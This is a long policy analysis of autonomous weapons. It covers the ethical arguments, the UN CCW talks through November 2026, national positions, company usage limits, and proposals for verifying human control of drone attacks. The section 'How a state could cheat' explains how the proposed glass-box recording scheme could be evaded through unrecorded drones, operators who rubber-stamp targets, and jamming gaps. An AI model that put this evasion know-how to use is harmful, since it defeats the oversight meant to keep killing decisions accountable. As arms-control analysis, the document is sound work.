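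In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow published the best-known argument about responsibility, which holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. If an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered, there may be no such person. Its programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, its commander did not choose the victims and could not have predicted the choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told the Geneva talks in March that meaningful accountability is possible only if people keep meaningful control of the weapons.

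People can be responsible for things they cannot fully predict. Someone who lets a vicious dog loose in a playground is to blame for the bites, even without knowing which child it will attack. A commander who releases a weapon with a known error rate among people who may surrender takes a similar risk. This reasoning closes much of the responsibility gap, but not all of it. Most war crimes require intent or something close to it, so if a well-tested weapon fails in a way nobody foresaw, there may be no crime to punish and the state may only owe compensation, as when an ordinary missile malfunctions.

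Others object in principle to letting machines decide to kill. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called machines that can take lives without human control "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant", according to the American radio station WZDM. The argument is that killing a person can be acceptable only if somebody has recognised that a human life is at stake and found sufficient reason to take it. Software only matches a pattern, so on this view a killing it decides on violates the victim's dignity even if the victim is a lawful target.

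People rarely give enemy soldiers that much consideration either. A gunner who shells a trench from 20 kilometres away has not thought about each man in it. If dignity rules out autonomous weapons, it seems to rule out a lot of ordinary warfare too. Defenders of the argument could reply that the gunner at least decided to shell that trench at that moment, and that most states have banned anti-personnel landmines. Either way, the argument doesn't apply to machines that shoot down missiles.

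Another argument for a ban is that autonomous weapons make war easier to start and harder to control. The evidence is mixed. Sending machines carries less political risk for a government than sending soldiers, but players in Lin-Greenberg's wargames reacted mildly when they lost a machine, and cheap drones might help Taiwan deter an invasion. Unlike the other arguments, which concern what a single weapon does to its victim, this one depends on how many weapons rivals own and where they put them.

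### If the weapons worked perfectly

Many of these arguments rely on machines making mistakes. The table shows how each argument would be affected if engineers built an autonomous weapon that attacked only targets its commander could lawfully have attacked in person.

| Argument for a ban | With a perfect weapon |
|---|---|
| Machines cannot apply the law | Fails |
| Nobody is responsible | Mostly fails, since there would be no accidental crimes to answer for |
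| Killing by algorithm violates dignity | Survives unchanged |
| War becomes easier to start | Survives, and may get stronger |
| Machines start fights by accident | Mostly fails, though two swarms could still escalate by reacting to each other |
| A few people could kill a city | Survives if the owner can remove the legal limits |

The last row depends on whether a "perfect" weapon is one that always follows the law, and so never massacres civilians, or one that always follows its owner's orders, including an order to massacre them. The difference between the two may be a few lines of code. Better software would make Russell's mass attack more practical.

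A treaty justified only by the unreliability of autonomous weapons might not last, because its members would lose their reason for staying as the software improved. Concerns about human dignity and strategic stability would last longer, but governments disagree about dignity and seldom discuss stability in Geneva.

### The arguments against new law

Russia mainly argues that the existing rules are enough. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that Moscow sees no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions, according to the United Nations' machine transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Humanitarian law forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so a weapon that can only be used that way is already illegal, and one that can comply with the law needs no ban. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions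 also requires many states to review the legality of new weapons, as Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) mentions.

General rules leave practical questions open, such as how many hours a drone may search before its commander's information is too old. Each state now answers these questions itself, usually in secret. Governments have banned particular weapons even when general rules already applied. In 1995 they added a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that prohibits lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them in battle.

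The United States made a humanitarian case for autonomy in its statement to the talks, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020). It argued that the benefits of these technologies matter as much as the risks because they can help armies comply with the law. A weapon that checks its target at the last second and turns away from a school bus could save people whom an unguided shell would kill.

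That is possible, but there is little evidence of it yet, and the drone in Zaporizhzhia killed three people through a navigation error. Much of the gain in precision also comes from homing, which works just as well after a person picks the target. Supporters of autonomous selection would have to show that machines choose targets better than people do, not only that they aim better, to justify it on these grounds.

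For years, American diplomats also objected that governments had not agreed on a definition. In a 2024 submission, the United States said this disagreement had led governments to want different outcomes from the talks. The objection became much weaker in September 2026, when all the parties accepted a common characterisation and the American delegate praised it as "flexible and clear".

The objection that rivals would not comply is harder to answer. In 2023, Breaking Defense described American fears that a treaty would put the countries that obeyed it at a disadvantage. A state that gave up autonomous weapons while its enemy kept them could lose a war, and cheating would be difficult to detect when the forbidden part is software. Supporters of a ban reply that the treaties on chemical weapons and landmines changed how armies behaved, even though some governments cheated or stayed out. But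 most armies could do without those weapons, whereas Ukraine, which is short of soldiers and faces constant jamming, would lose much more by giving up autonomous ones.

### Prohibit some, regulate the rest

Most governments that want a treaty support a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit the worst autonomous weapons and set conditions for using the others. They do not want to ban every autonomous weapon, since that would include the guns that protect ships from missiles.

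The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) made the most influential proposal in 2021. It would prohibit weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately understand and predict, for example because the software keeps learning after launch. It would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. States could keep other autonomous weapons, but would have to limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of an attack, for instance by using the weapons only where there are no civilians. A person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time.

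| Weapon | Probable status under the Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|
| Ship's close-in gun that fires at missiles | Allowed, with a crew able to stop it |
| Loitering munition that hunts radars | Allowed, with limits on area and flight time |
| Swarm that attacks an invasion fleet | Allowed, if its users can keep civilian ships out of danger |
| Drones told to destroy everything in an area, as reportedly happened near Bakhmut | Prohibited, because they target people |
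| Drone that learns to attack new kinds of object during its flight | Prohibited as unpredictable |

Under the ban on targeting people, machines would not have to make the hardest judgements, such as whether a wounded soldier is still fighting. The ban would also answer most of the objection about dignity. The distinction between people and objects is somewhat artificial, because a drone that destroys a tank kills the crew too. Armies would dislike the ban because a soldier on foot is as lawful a target as a tank, and drones in Ukraine attack both.

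The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is the part of the proposal most useful against superweapons, because a swarm meant to kill a city's population has to target people. A rule against making such drones would leave fewer of them to misuse or steal, while a rule only against using them would add little, since massacring civilians is already a crime.

### How the talks began

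The parties to the CCW decided in 2013 to discuss these weapons, and held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016. They then created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019. Any party can block a decision, and at the 2021 review conference the parties could not agree to start negotiations. They extended the talks for a year under a mandate that Stop Killer Robots called ambiguous.

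In October 2023, Guterres and the president of the Red Cross jointly called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The following month, the parties gave the GGE a more cautious mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. This mandate covered only the ingredients of a document and left open whether the document would be binding.

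Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where a resolution can pass by majority vote. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject in December 2023 and asked Guterres to collect governments' views, which he published in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). In 2025, 156 states voted for a text urging the GGE to finish its elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). These resolutions show what most governments want but are not legally binding.

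### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese article that draws on the UN documents, summarises the result. A weapon falls outside the characterisation if the person who plans or carries out the attack decides on the particular target and the timing. For weapons that fall inside it, the report sets out measures to help states obey humanitarian law:

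- Armies should use the weapons under a responsible human chain of command.
- They should place suitable limits on the scale of the operation, the types of target, the duration and the area.
- They should be able to stop or disable the weapons where feasible.
- They should guard against biased data and against automation bias.
- They cannot transfer responsibility to a machine.

The group's chair added that people must be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. None of this is binding by itself.

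Earlier drafts went further. In August the ICRC (2026) defended the prohibitions in the July draft and warned states not to weaken its definition. At the last session, Russia, the United States and some others insisted on cuts, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Delegates removed references to design and development, to ethics, and to the need for weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Ireland also regretted the loss of legal reviews for modified weapons, and Norway regretted the loss of the idea that a person should authorise major changes to a weapon's mission or targets.

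The wording on control was also a compromise. Varella (2026) reports in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* that the American delegation objected to the term "human control" at the March session and suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead. The final report uses "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said at the closing meeting that this phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. It also said that the group's work should not become the basis of a binding treaty. The consensus was therefore partly an agreement on words that governments interpret differently.

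If an army sent ten drones to destroy everything in a square kilometre of front line, the September text would require the commander to limit the area and duration of the attack, judge that it was lawful and, if feasible, keep some way to stop it. The text does not specifically forbid letting the drones target people, but the Red Cross proposal does.

### Two more years

On 29 October 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted to urge the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained.

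The vote overstates support for a treaty, because an "instrument" can be non-binding. Halfway through the review conference in November, 98 states backed a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That is still a large majority of the governments that take an active interest in the subject. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of starting negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, or 55% of its 128 members.

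The conference began badly on 16 November, when Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. Delegates never did adopt an agenda or rules of procedure. They had several plans for the GGE in front of them, which 日本時事新聞 compares:

| Plan | What the GGE would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
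|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Another proposal before the conference | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International, says negotiators spent hours on a handful of words, including "negotiate". Some countries objected to that word, and the conference settled on "elaborate", its president told AFP in a story published by The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

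The new mandate is a modest step forward because the GGE will now write the instrument itself instead of a list of elements. Its first meeting under this mandate will be from 1 to 5 March 2027. Its 2028 report is to recommend whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol, but the group must agree on that recommendation by consensus, so the United States or Russia can block it, as either could have in 2026. Guterres's target of a treaty by the end of 2026 is out of reach. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

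### Where nine governments stand

The table draws mainly on official statements at the September meeting, with later votes and proposals where they make a position clearer.

| Country | What it asked for | Position on a binding treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Several more years of expert work, and voluntary exchanges about national practice | Opposed |
| Russia | Freedom for each state to decide how it keeps weapons under human control | Opposed |
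| China | A next mandate that every party can accept | Unclear; abstained in October |
| Britain | A new mandate with broad support, inside the CCW | Did not ask for one |
| France | More work on testing, modified weapons and accountability | Open to negotiating an instrument, if others agree |
| Germany | A "meaningful instrument" inside the CCW | Did not say whether it should be binding |
| Peru | Specific rules on which weapons to prohibit and which to regulate | Left the legal form open |
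| Israel | More discussion that does not prejudge the outcome | Opposed |
| India | Enough time to deliberate, and no stigma for new technology | Did not ask for one |

During the autumn, the American position changed more in tone than in substance. In September, the US delegate called the GGE's report a collective success and asked for time to develop it. In a working paper dated 4 November, the United States argued that a non-binding document would be best because states could apply it at once and revise it as technology changed. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Both points have some merit, but governments can easily ignore a document that is so simple to revise.

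China's position is the hardest to interpret. Its September statement was only a few sentences long. China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its 2022 description of "unacceptable" ones covers only weapons that, among other things, cannot be stopped once launched. Few armies would want such a weapon, so this ban would barely restrict China.

France and Germany are closer to the treaty's supporters than Britain is, but neither insisted on a binding text. Peru chaired the committee responsible for the subject at the review conference, which may help explain why it stressed bridging differences. India, which borders two nuclear-armed rivals, was unusually frank about its reasons, reminding others that states "inhabit different security realities".

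### Companies that refuse

Some technology companies have set limits themselves. After employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged in 2022 not to arm their general-purpose robots.

In early 2026 one such limit led to a dispute with the US government. Anthropic refused to lift its ban on using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an enemy might exploit, and Anthropic went to court. American forces nevertheless kept using Claude during the war with Iran.

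Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day be necessary for national defence. The company did not argue that they are wrong in principle, so its objection would not apply to a technically perfect weapon.

OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon reportedly bars the use of its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where human control is required. This limit is weaker than it sounds because Pentagon policy lets a weapon choose its own targets once officials have approved the weapon and a commander has decided to deploy it.

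Neither company's terms would do much to prevent a mass drone attack. The drones that reportedly chose targets in Ukraine used small recognition programs, not large language models, and anyone can download similar software. Company limits matter more for planning and intelligence work, where armies use the largest models, although a government can usually find another supplier.

### A forum built for another problem

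The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) exists to restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, so its diplomats ask what a weapon does to the people near it. At the preparatory meeting in September, more than 20 governments spent a morning discussing autonomous weapons. South Africa mentioned rising military spending, and Austria mentioned the effect on peace and security. According to the United Nations transcript, nobody mentioned nuclear forces, swarms, arms races or accidental escalation.

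A lawful weapon can still be destabilising. A swarm that hunted only missile launchers in an empty forest could fully comply with the September text, because launchers are military targets and no civilians would be nearby, but it could also frighten a nuclear power into launching early. Conversely, an automatic gun that shot at people crossing a border would violate the Red Cross's proposed ban but would not threaten anyone's nuclear weapons.

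The September text has other gaps if the aim is stability. It does not cap how many weapons a state may own and, without the references to design and development, does not restrict building them either. It also deals only with humanitarian law, most of which applies once an armed conflict has begun. It would largely not cover two rival swarms patrolling a border in a crisis until they started shooting, when it might be too late.

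Some of the text's measures could help incidentally. If both sides limited their swarms to a fixed area and kept a working off switch, an unintended clash would be less likely to spread. But these limits would reassure a rival only if it knew about them and believed in them, and the text does not require anyone to disclose them.

The General Assembly has a wider mandate, and its 2023 resolution mentioned the risks of an arms race and of a lower threshold for conflict. Governments also discuss military AI more generally in other forums. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) warned that governments may be missing a chance to connect those discussions with the talks on autonomous weapons.

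### Staying in the convention or leaving it

Campaigners have precedents for negotiating a ban without consensus. When the CCW produced only weak limits on landmines in 1996, Canada and others negotiated a full ban outside it, which states signed the following year. A similar process led to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Because a majority can set the terms in such a process, it could move faster and include the prohibitions that Russia and the United States removed in September.

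Singapore argued for keeping the talks in their current forum. Its delegate said many would consider a binding treaty the gold standard, but one without the states most capable of building these weapons would "hardly be considered effective". South Africa, which wants negotiations to start at once, also opposed moving them elsewhere, warning that separate forums could deepen the divisions.

Negotiating within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) does not guarantee that the main military powers will be bound. Each CCW protocol applies only to the states that join it, and by May 2026 only 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined the protocol on blinding lasers. Because the CCW works by consensus, the United States and Russia can veto a text, but they could also agree to one and then never join it. Both joined the laser protocol, as did China, but no army depended on blinding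 lasers, whereas autonomous drones are already part of these countries' military plans.

An outside treaty could still help protect civilians. Its members would stop using drones that hunt people, and might stop exporting them or helping others to make them. Companies and investors elsewhere might then avoid the business. But members may leave when they feel threatened. By early 2026, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of Russia.

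A treaty without the United States, Russia and China would do very little for strategic stability, since the most dangerous encounters would be between weapons it did not cover. It could weaken deterrence if Taiwan's supporters gave up drones that China kept. A weak text that all three accepted might be worth more, but only if it limited something that matters in a crisis, which the September text mostly does not. Rivals may find it easier to agree on narrower limits among themselves.

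Supporters of a treaty do not need to choose where to negotiate it until the GGE reports in 2028. In September, Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. The 70 parties that favour negotiations could call one, although the CCW's members have always adopted protocols by consensus. The General Assembly could also open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

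## Verification and narrower limits

Rivals are unlikely to give up a useful weapon unless they can tell whether the other side has done the same. With autonomous weapons, they mostly can't, at least before a war starts. Some narrower limits are easier to check because they concern where the weapons go or who buys them rather than what their software does.

### Why inspectors cannot see autonomy

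An inspector can count missiles or measure a tank's gun, but an autonomous drone and a remotely piloted one can have identical hardware. Altmann and Sauer note that the difference may be one checkbox on a screen. No army would let foreigners read the software that runs its weapons. Even if one did, it could reload the forbidden version within minutes of the inspection.

A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to verify. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024) explains that inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns and weapon mounts under the wings. But around 40 countries already had armed drones and were not going to give them up. Inspections would also miss an FPV drone whose pilot straps on the warhead just before take-off.

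Developing autonomous weapons might still leave traces. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) argued in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that powerful systems would need extensive testing under full autonomous control, which would be hard to hide. Their argument is less reassuring now because a state can test its target-selection software on video from ordinary piloted flights.

### The glass box

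Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking attacks afterwards. A treaty would require a person to order every attack by an uncrewed weapon, and the weapon's owner would have to keep evidence of the order. The evidence would depend on a "glass box", a recorder whose design is public. The scheme has five steps:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The weapon records when it fired. The state keeps all these records.
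2. Software computes a "hash" of the console's record. This is a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters even one bit of the record, and it does not reveal what the record contains. A glass box in the console stores the code with the time of the order.
3. The console sends the code to a second glass box on the weapon. If the weapon holds the code and fired after the time of the order, the two were in contact and the order came first.
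4. An international organisation collects the codes during regular inspections or over a secure link. Anyone who stole them would learn nothing useful about the fighting.
5. Months later, the organisation chooses some attacks, either at random or because of a complaint, and asks for the full records. If a record still produces the same code, nobody has changed it.

Altmann expects the delay to be long enough that the records no longer matter to the fighting, though probably not much longer than a year. Armies already record their remote-controlled attacks, and the necessary software is in common use, so the extra cost should be small.

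Random checks can catch violations even when they cover a small share of attacks. Suppose a state carries out 10,000 attacks, 100 of them without an order from a person. If the organisation examines 300 attacks at random, it has about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 100.

### How a state could cheat

That calculation works only if the illegal attacks are on the list. The simplest way to cheat would be to use drones without a glass box. The organisation would then have to hear about the attack from the victim and discover that no code matched it. The owner could deny that the drone was its own, or say that shelling had destroyed the console.

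A state could also make a misleading record. The hash shows that nobody changed the record later, not that the operator made a real decision. Software could choose every target while a person pressed the button each time. The timestamps would expose the worst cases, such as an operator who approved 500 targets in a minute, an average of 0.12 seconds each, but not an operator who waited 20 seconds and approved whatever the software chose. Altmann suggests looking for reactions that seem too fast, or for more separate groups of drones than the available operators could control.

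Drones that explode on impact also destroy their own glass box. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the console just before the attack. But jamming often cuts the link during the last few hundred metres, so the record could show the pilot locking on to a target but not whether the software then switched to another one. Altmann leaves the rules for such drones to future research, although these weapons now make up most of the attack drones in Ukraine.

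For strategic stability, the biggest weakness is the delay in detecting violations. A state could obey the treaty for years, then load autonomous software on the first day of a war. The glass box might prove this months later, which would not reassure a leader who fears an imminent surprise attack. Gubrud and Altmann thought their measures were sufficient for weapons aimed at people and nonstrategic targets, but they thought strategic dangers might need stronger ones.

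### Evidence from wreckage and locked chips

A newer proposal, *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025), does not need the owner's help. It recommends looking for reactions faster than a person's, for hundreds of drones that adapt to events together, and for evidence in crashed drones. A drone that cannot receive commands probably acted on its own. One without a chip designed for AI probably did not choose its own target, though this clue may become weaker as recognition software gets smaller.

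Investigators in Zaporizhzhia used similar methods, but Russia had left the drone's computer unencrypted and may not do so again. If a drone has a receiver, the wreckage may not show whether anyone was using it.

Locked hardware might offer reassurance before an attack. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe sealing an AI chip in with a second processor that can prove what the chip is doing or block forbidden uses. In a drone, the second processor might block any attack that lacks a signed order from a person. Two rivals could each supply one such processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed.

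Aarne and Petrie call the military version "quite speculative". They do not know how to stop an owner from swapping the chip when war begins, or how to let a rival check the drone without learning its secrets. Also, their system for overseeing chip production is meant for the most powerful chips, while cheap drones use much weaker ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

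### Why earlier agreements worked or failed

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s but none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

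An agreement can work without inspectors if armies have little reason to cheat. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has no compliance measures, yet Gubrud and Altmann count it among the rules that states regularly respect. Armies could keep lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and had plenty of other ways to stop an enemy soldier. Altmann and Sauer see the ban as a model because it prohibits a practice rather than a technology. But autonomy is much more useful to armies than blinding people, so they would have a stronger incentive to break an agreement limiting it.

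The landmine treaty relies on its members' reports and on campaigners who investigate them. Gubrud and Altmann describe the campaigners' Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor as the treaty's de facto verification system. This works partly because people can count mines in a warehouse and find them in the ground. The treaty did not stop members that felt threatened by Russia from leaving. Autonomous weapons would also be harder for campaigners to monitor, because a victim's wounds do not show whether a person or a program chose the target.

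The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest inspections of the four precedents. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how inspectors visit declared sites, take samples and compare states' declarations with trade records. They also monitor chemicals that have civilian uses. By 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. But Syria joined in 2013 and used sarin again in 2017. Investigators could prove this because sarin leaves chemical traces, whereas target-selection software leaves no evidence outside the machines that run it.

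The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement restricted how American and Soviet warships behaved around each other, without limiting their weapons. The ships had often harassed each other, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The two navies agreed to keep a safe distance, to signal their intentions and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships. Officers met every year to discuss complaints.

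The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union worked because neither navy wanted to lose a ship by accident and each crew could see whether the other was obeying the rules. It could not settle political disputes. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right to sail there.

### Seven narrower limits

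| Limit | Danger it reduces | Can anyone check it? | Does it suit the strongest states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Massacres | Partly, after an attack | Doubtful while they expect to fight infantry |
| Limit on swarm size | Mass attacks that saturate defences | Poorly for small drones, better for large carriers | No, since both the US and China want large drone forces |
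| Nuclear forces off the target list | Nuclear escalation in a conventional war | Mostly after a violation | Partly |
| Rules for encounters | Accidental clashes | Yes, except under water | Yes |
| Hotlines | Escalation after an accident | Yes, by calling | Yes |
| Processors separate from firing circuits | Quick conversion of piloted weapons | Yes, by opening samples | Perhaps, if they can keep homing |
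| Export controls | Mass attacks by armed groups | Partly, through sales records | Mostly, though exporters lose sales |

JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross repeated their call in August 2026 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Investigators who recover a drone may find a list of the objects it can recognise. Finding "person" on the list would not prove a violation, because a drone might recognise people in order to avoid them. Investigators would also need the drone's instructions for what to do after it recognises a person.

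A broader treaty would deprive the major powers of a way to attack infantry, but Russell argues in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* that they have "every reason" to support one. If they want to stop armed groups from building weapons of mass destruction, they should not let manufacturers sell such weapons to those groups.

**Swarm size.** A limit on how many drones may coordinate would be another rule about software. A limit on how many a state may own seems more practical. Aarne and Petrie think a promise not to build up huge drone forces would be relatively easy to verify, but that seems too optimistic for small drones. Four shipping containers could hold 10,000 packed FPV drones, and a state could also convert civilian drones. Inspectors could more easily count the aircraft and launch trucks that carry swarms, much as Cold War treaties counted missile launchers. But such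 a limit would conflict with American plans for defending Taiwan, and China would give up some of its manufacturing advantage.

Rivals could promise not to use autonomous weapons against each other's nuclear weapons, warning radars and command posts. India and Pakistan signed a related agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of the sites every year. Nobody can verify in advance that such a promise will hold.

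*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a similar problem for a country that gains a huge lead in AI. A public promise is credible if breaking it would hurt the country more than it would help. Such a promise could prevent careless escalation in a conventional war, such as a general hitting an early-warning radar just to help some drones get through, because the damage to the country's reputation might outweigh the gain. It could not prevent a planned first strike that could disarm the country's main enemy, because reputation would hardly matter by comparison.

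Keep-out zones would make the promise more concrete, for example by barring underwater drones from the approaches to submarine bases. The owner of the base could watch for intruders there, but in the open ocean neither side could check much without revealing where its submarines were.

An agreement modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement could set minimum distances between opposing autonomous weapons, ban mock attacks and require a drone that loses its communications link to turn away. If two drones fly towards each other at 100 kilometres an hour each, their supervisors have three minutes to react when the drones are 10 kilometres apart, but nine seconds when they are 500 metres apart. Each side could use its own radar to detect violations in the air and on the surface.

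Altmann and Sauer doubt that states would accept limits on encounters between swarms, because the limits would reduce their military capability too much. This is a good objection to wartime limits, but minimum distances in peacetime would reduce capability much less. Disputed territory is the harder problem, because agreeing on who must keep away can amount to agreeing on who owns it. Pilots may also take more risks around uncrewed aircraft. In March 2023, a Russian fighter damaged the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, forcing the drone's operators to crash it into the water.

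A hotline call cannot stop a fight that lasts seconds, but it can help leaders decide what to do next. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The channel will help only if someone answers, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

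**Firing circuits.** Russell recommends building remotely piloted weapons with no connection between the onboard processor and the firing circuit. A software update alone could not make such a weapon autonomous. An inspector could check this by opening a few samples and tracing the wires, which is much easier than checking code, but the owner could add a wire later.

The design is also of little use for drones that explode on impact, because their processor can attack by steering the drone into the target, without firing anything. Separating the circuits would be more useful for drones that drop bombs or carry guns.

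**Export controls.** Russell thinks nobody can stop the software from spreading, so governments should control the machines. Makers of civilian drones would have to check their customers, block flights in certain areas and build in hardware kill switches, while intelligence agencies would watch for people buying parts in bulk. He compares this with American limits on how much uranium a person may buy.

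Russell accepts that these measures would not stop small numbers of home-made weapons. They would work best against a group that wanted 100,000 drones, which is the more dangerous case. The major powers have a common interest here, but enforcement would be difficult. American computers reach Russia despite a ban, and a buyer can replace a drone's restricted software with a free autopilot. China's cooperation would matter most because China makes so many of the parts.

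### Political promises

Governments have also made promises without any means of checking them. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The states that endorsed it promise to test their systems, have senior officials oversee the most serious uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. An early version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final text left this out.

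The declaration is not binding and does not prohibit autonomous weapons. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still cites Australia's endorsement, but it is unclear how actively the United States now promotes it. The declaration may have encouraged allies to adopt similar procedures, but it cannot reassure rivals that have not joined.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was probably easy for both sides to accept, since leaders rarely want to give up that decision. The affirmation does not address conventional drones that threaten nuclear forces. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or accountability. He proposes technical talks on automatic "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that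 lead to nuclear escalation.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by "SI", the administration's term for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, also quotes a narrower version, in which no "major military operation" should start unless a human is involved.

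The effect of requiring human control depends on which decisions a person must make. Requiring a person to take part in every decision to attack would rule out most autonomous weapons. Requiring a person only to launch the operation would barely change current practice. It would allow a general to order an invasion and let thousands of drones choose their own targets.

Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that no written statement from the talks records the agreement, and that neither government has explained how it would work. Trump rejected global regulation of AI during the same trip, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put the agreement in writing and settle whether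 it covers every attack or only the order to begin.
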